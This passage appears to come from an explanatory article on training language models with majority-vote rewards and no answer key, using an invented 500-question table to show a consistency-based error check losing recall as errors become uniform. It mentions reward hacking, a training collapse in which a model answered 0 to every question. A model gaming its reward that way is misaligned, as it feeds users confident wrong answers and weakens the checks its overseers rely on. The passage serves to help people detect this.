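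The majority share is never lower than the average accuracy of the samples, because the right answer to a question can't be more common than the most common answer. The two differ only because of questions whose most common answer is wrong. If the samples agree on every question, the difference equals the error rate.

The next table is an invented example with 500 questions. In it, the check flags 80% of the errors that vary between samples and none of the errors that every sample repeats.

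| | Start | Update 200 | Update 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 72% | 70% |
| Average majority share | 76% | 89% | 98% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| Wrong answers | 200 | 140 | 150 |
| Wrong answers that every sample repeats | 40 | 63 | 135 |
| Errors the check catches | 128 | 62 | 12 |
| Errors the check misses | 72 | 78 | 138 |

At update 200, the model is more accurate and the difference has barely moved. A developer watching only those figures would see no problem, but the check now misses slightly more errors than at the start, and its recall has dropped from 64% to 44%. By update 600, accuracy has hardly changed and the check is nearly useless. Tracking the count of repeated errors would reveal the problem earlier. If most users look up whatever the check flags and trust the rest, the starting model would leave them with the fewest errors.

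Some warning signs can be spotted without an answer key. Rahman and colleagues advise watching for a reward that has levelled off while performance on other tests stays flat, which suggests that further training will not help. Sudden jumps in the reward and in the model's distance from its starting point are also warning signs, and both accompanied the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Two other useful measures are how often unrelated questions get the same final answer and how often the answer contradicts the reasoning before it. Both would have been high for the model that answered 0 to everything.

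People who use a model through a company's service usually can't see how the company trained it, but they can rerun the same labelled questions whenever the version changes. Recall measured on the old version is a poor guide to recall on the new one, even if the new one is more accurate.
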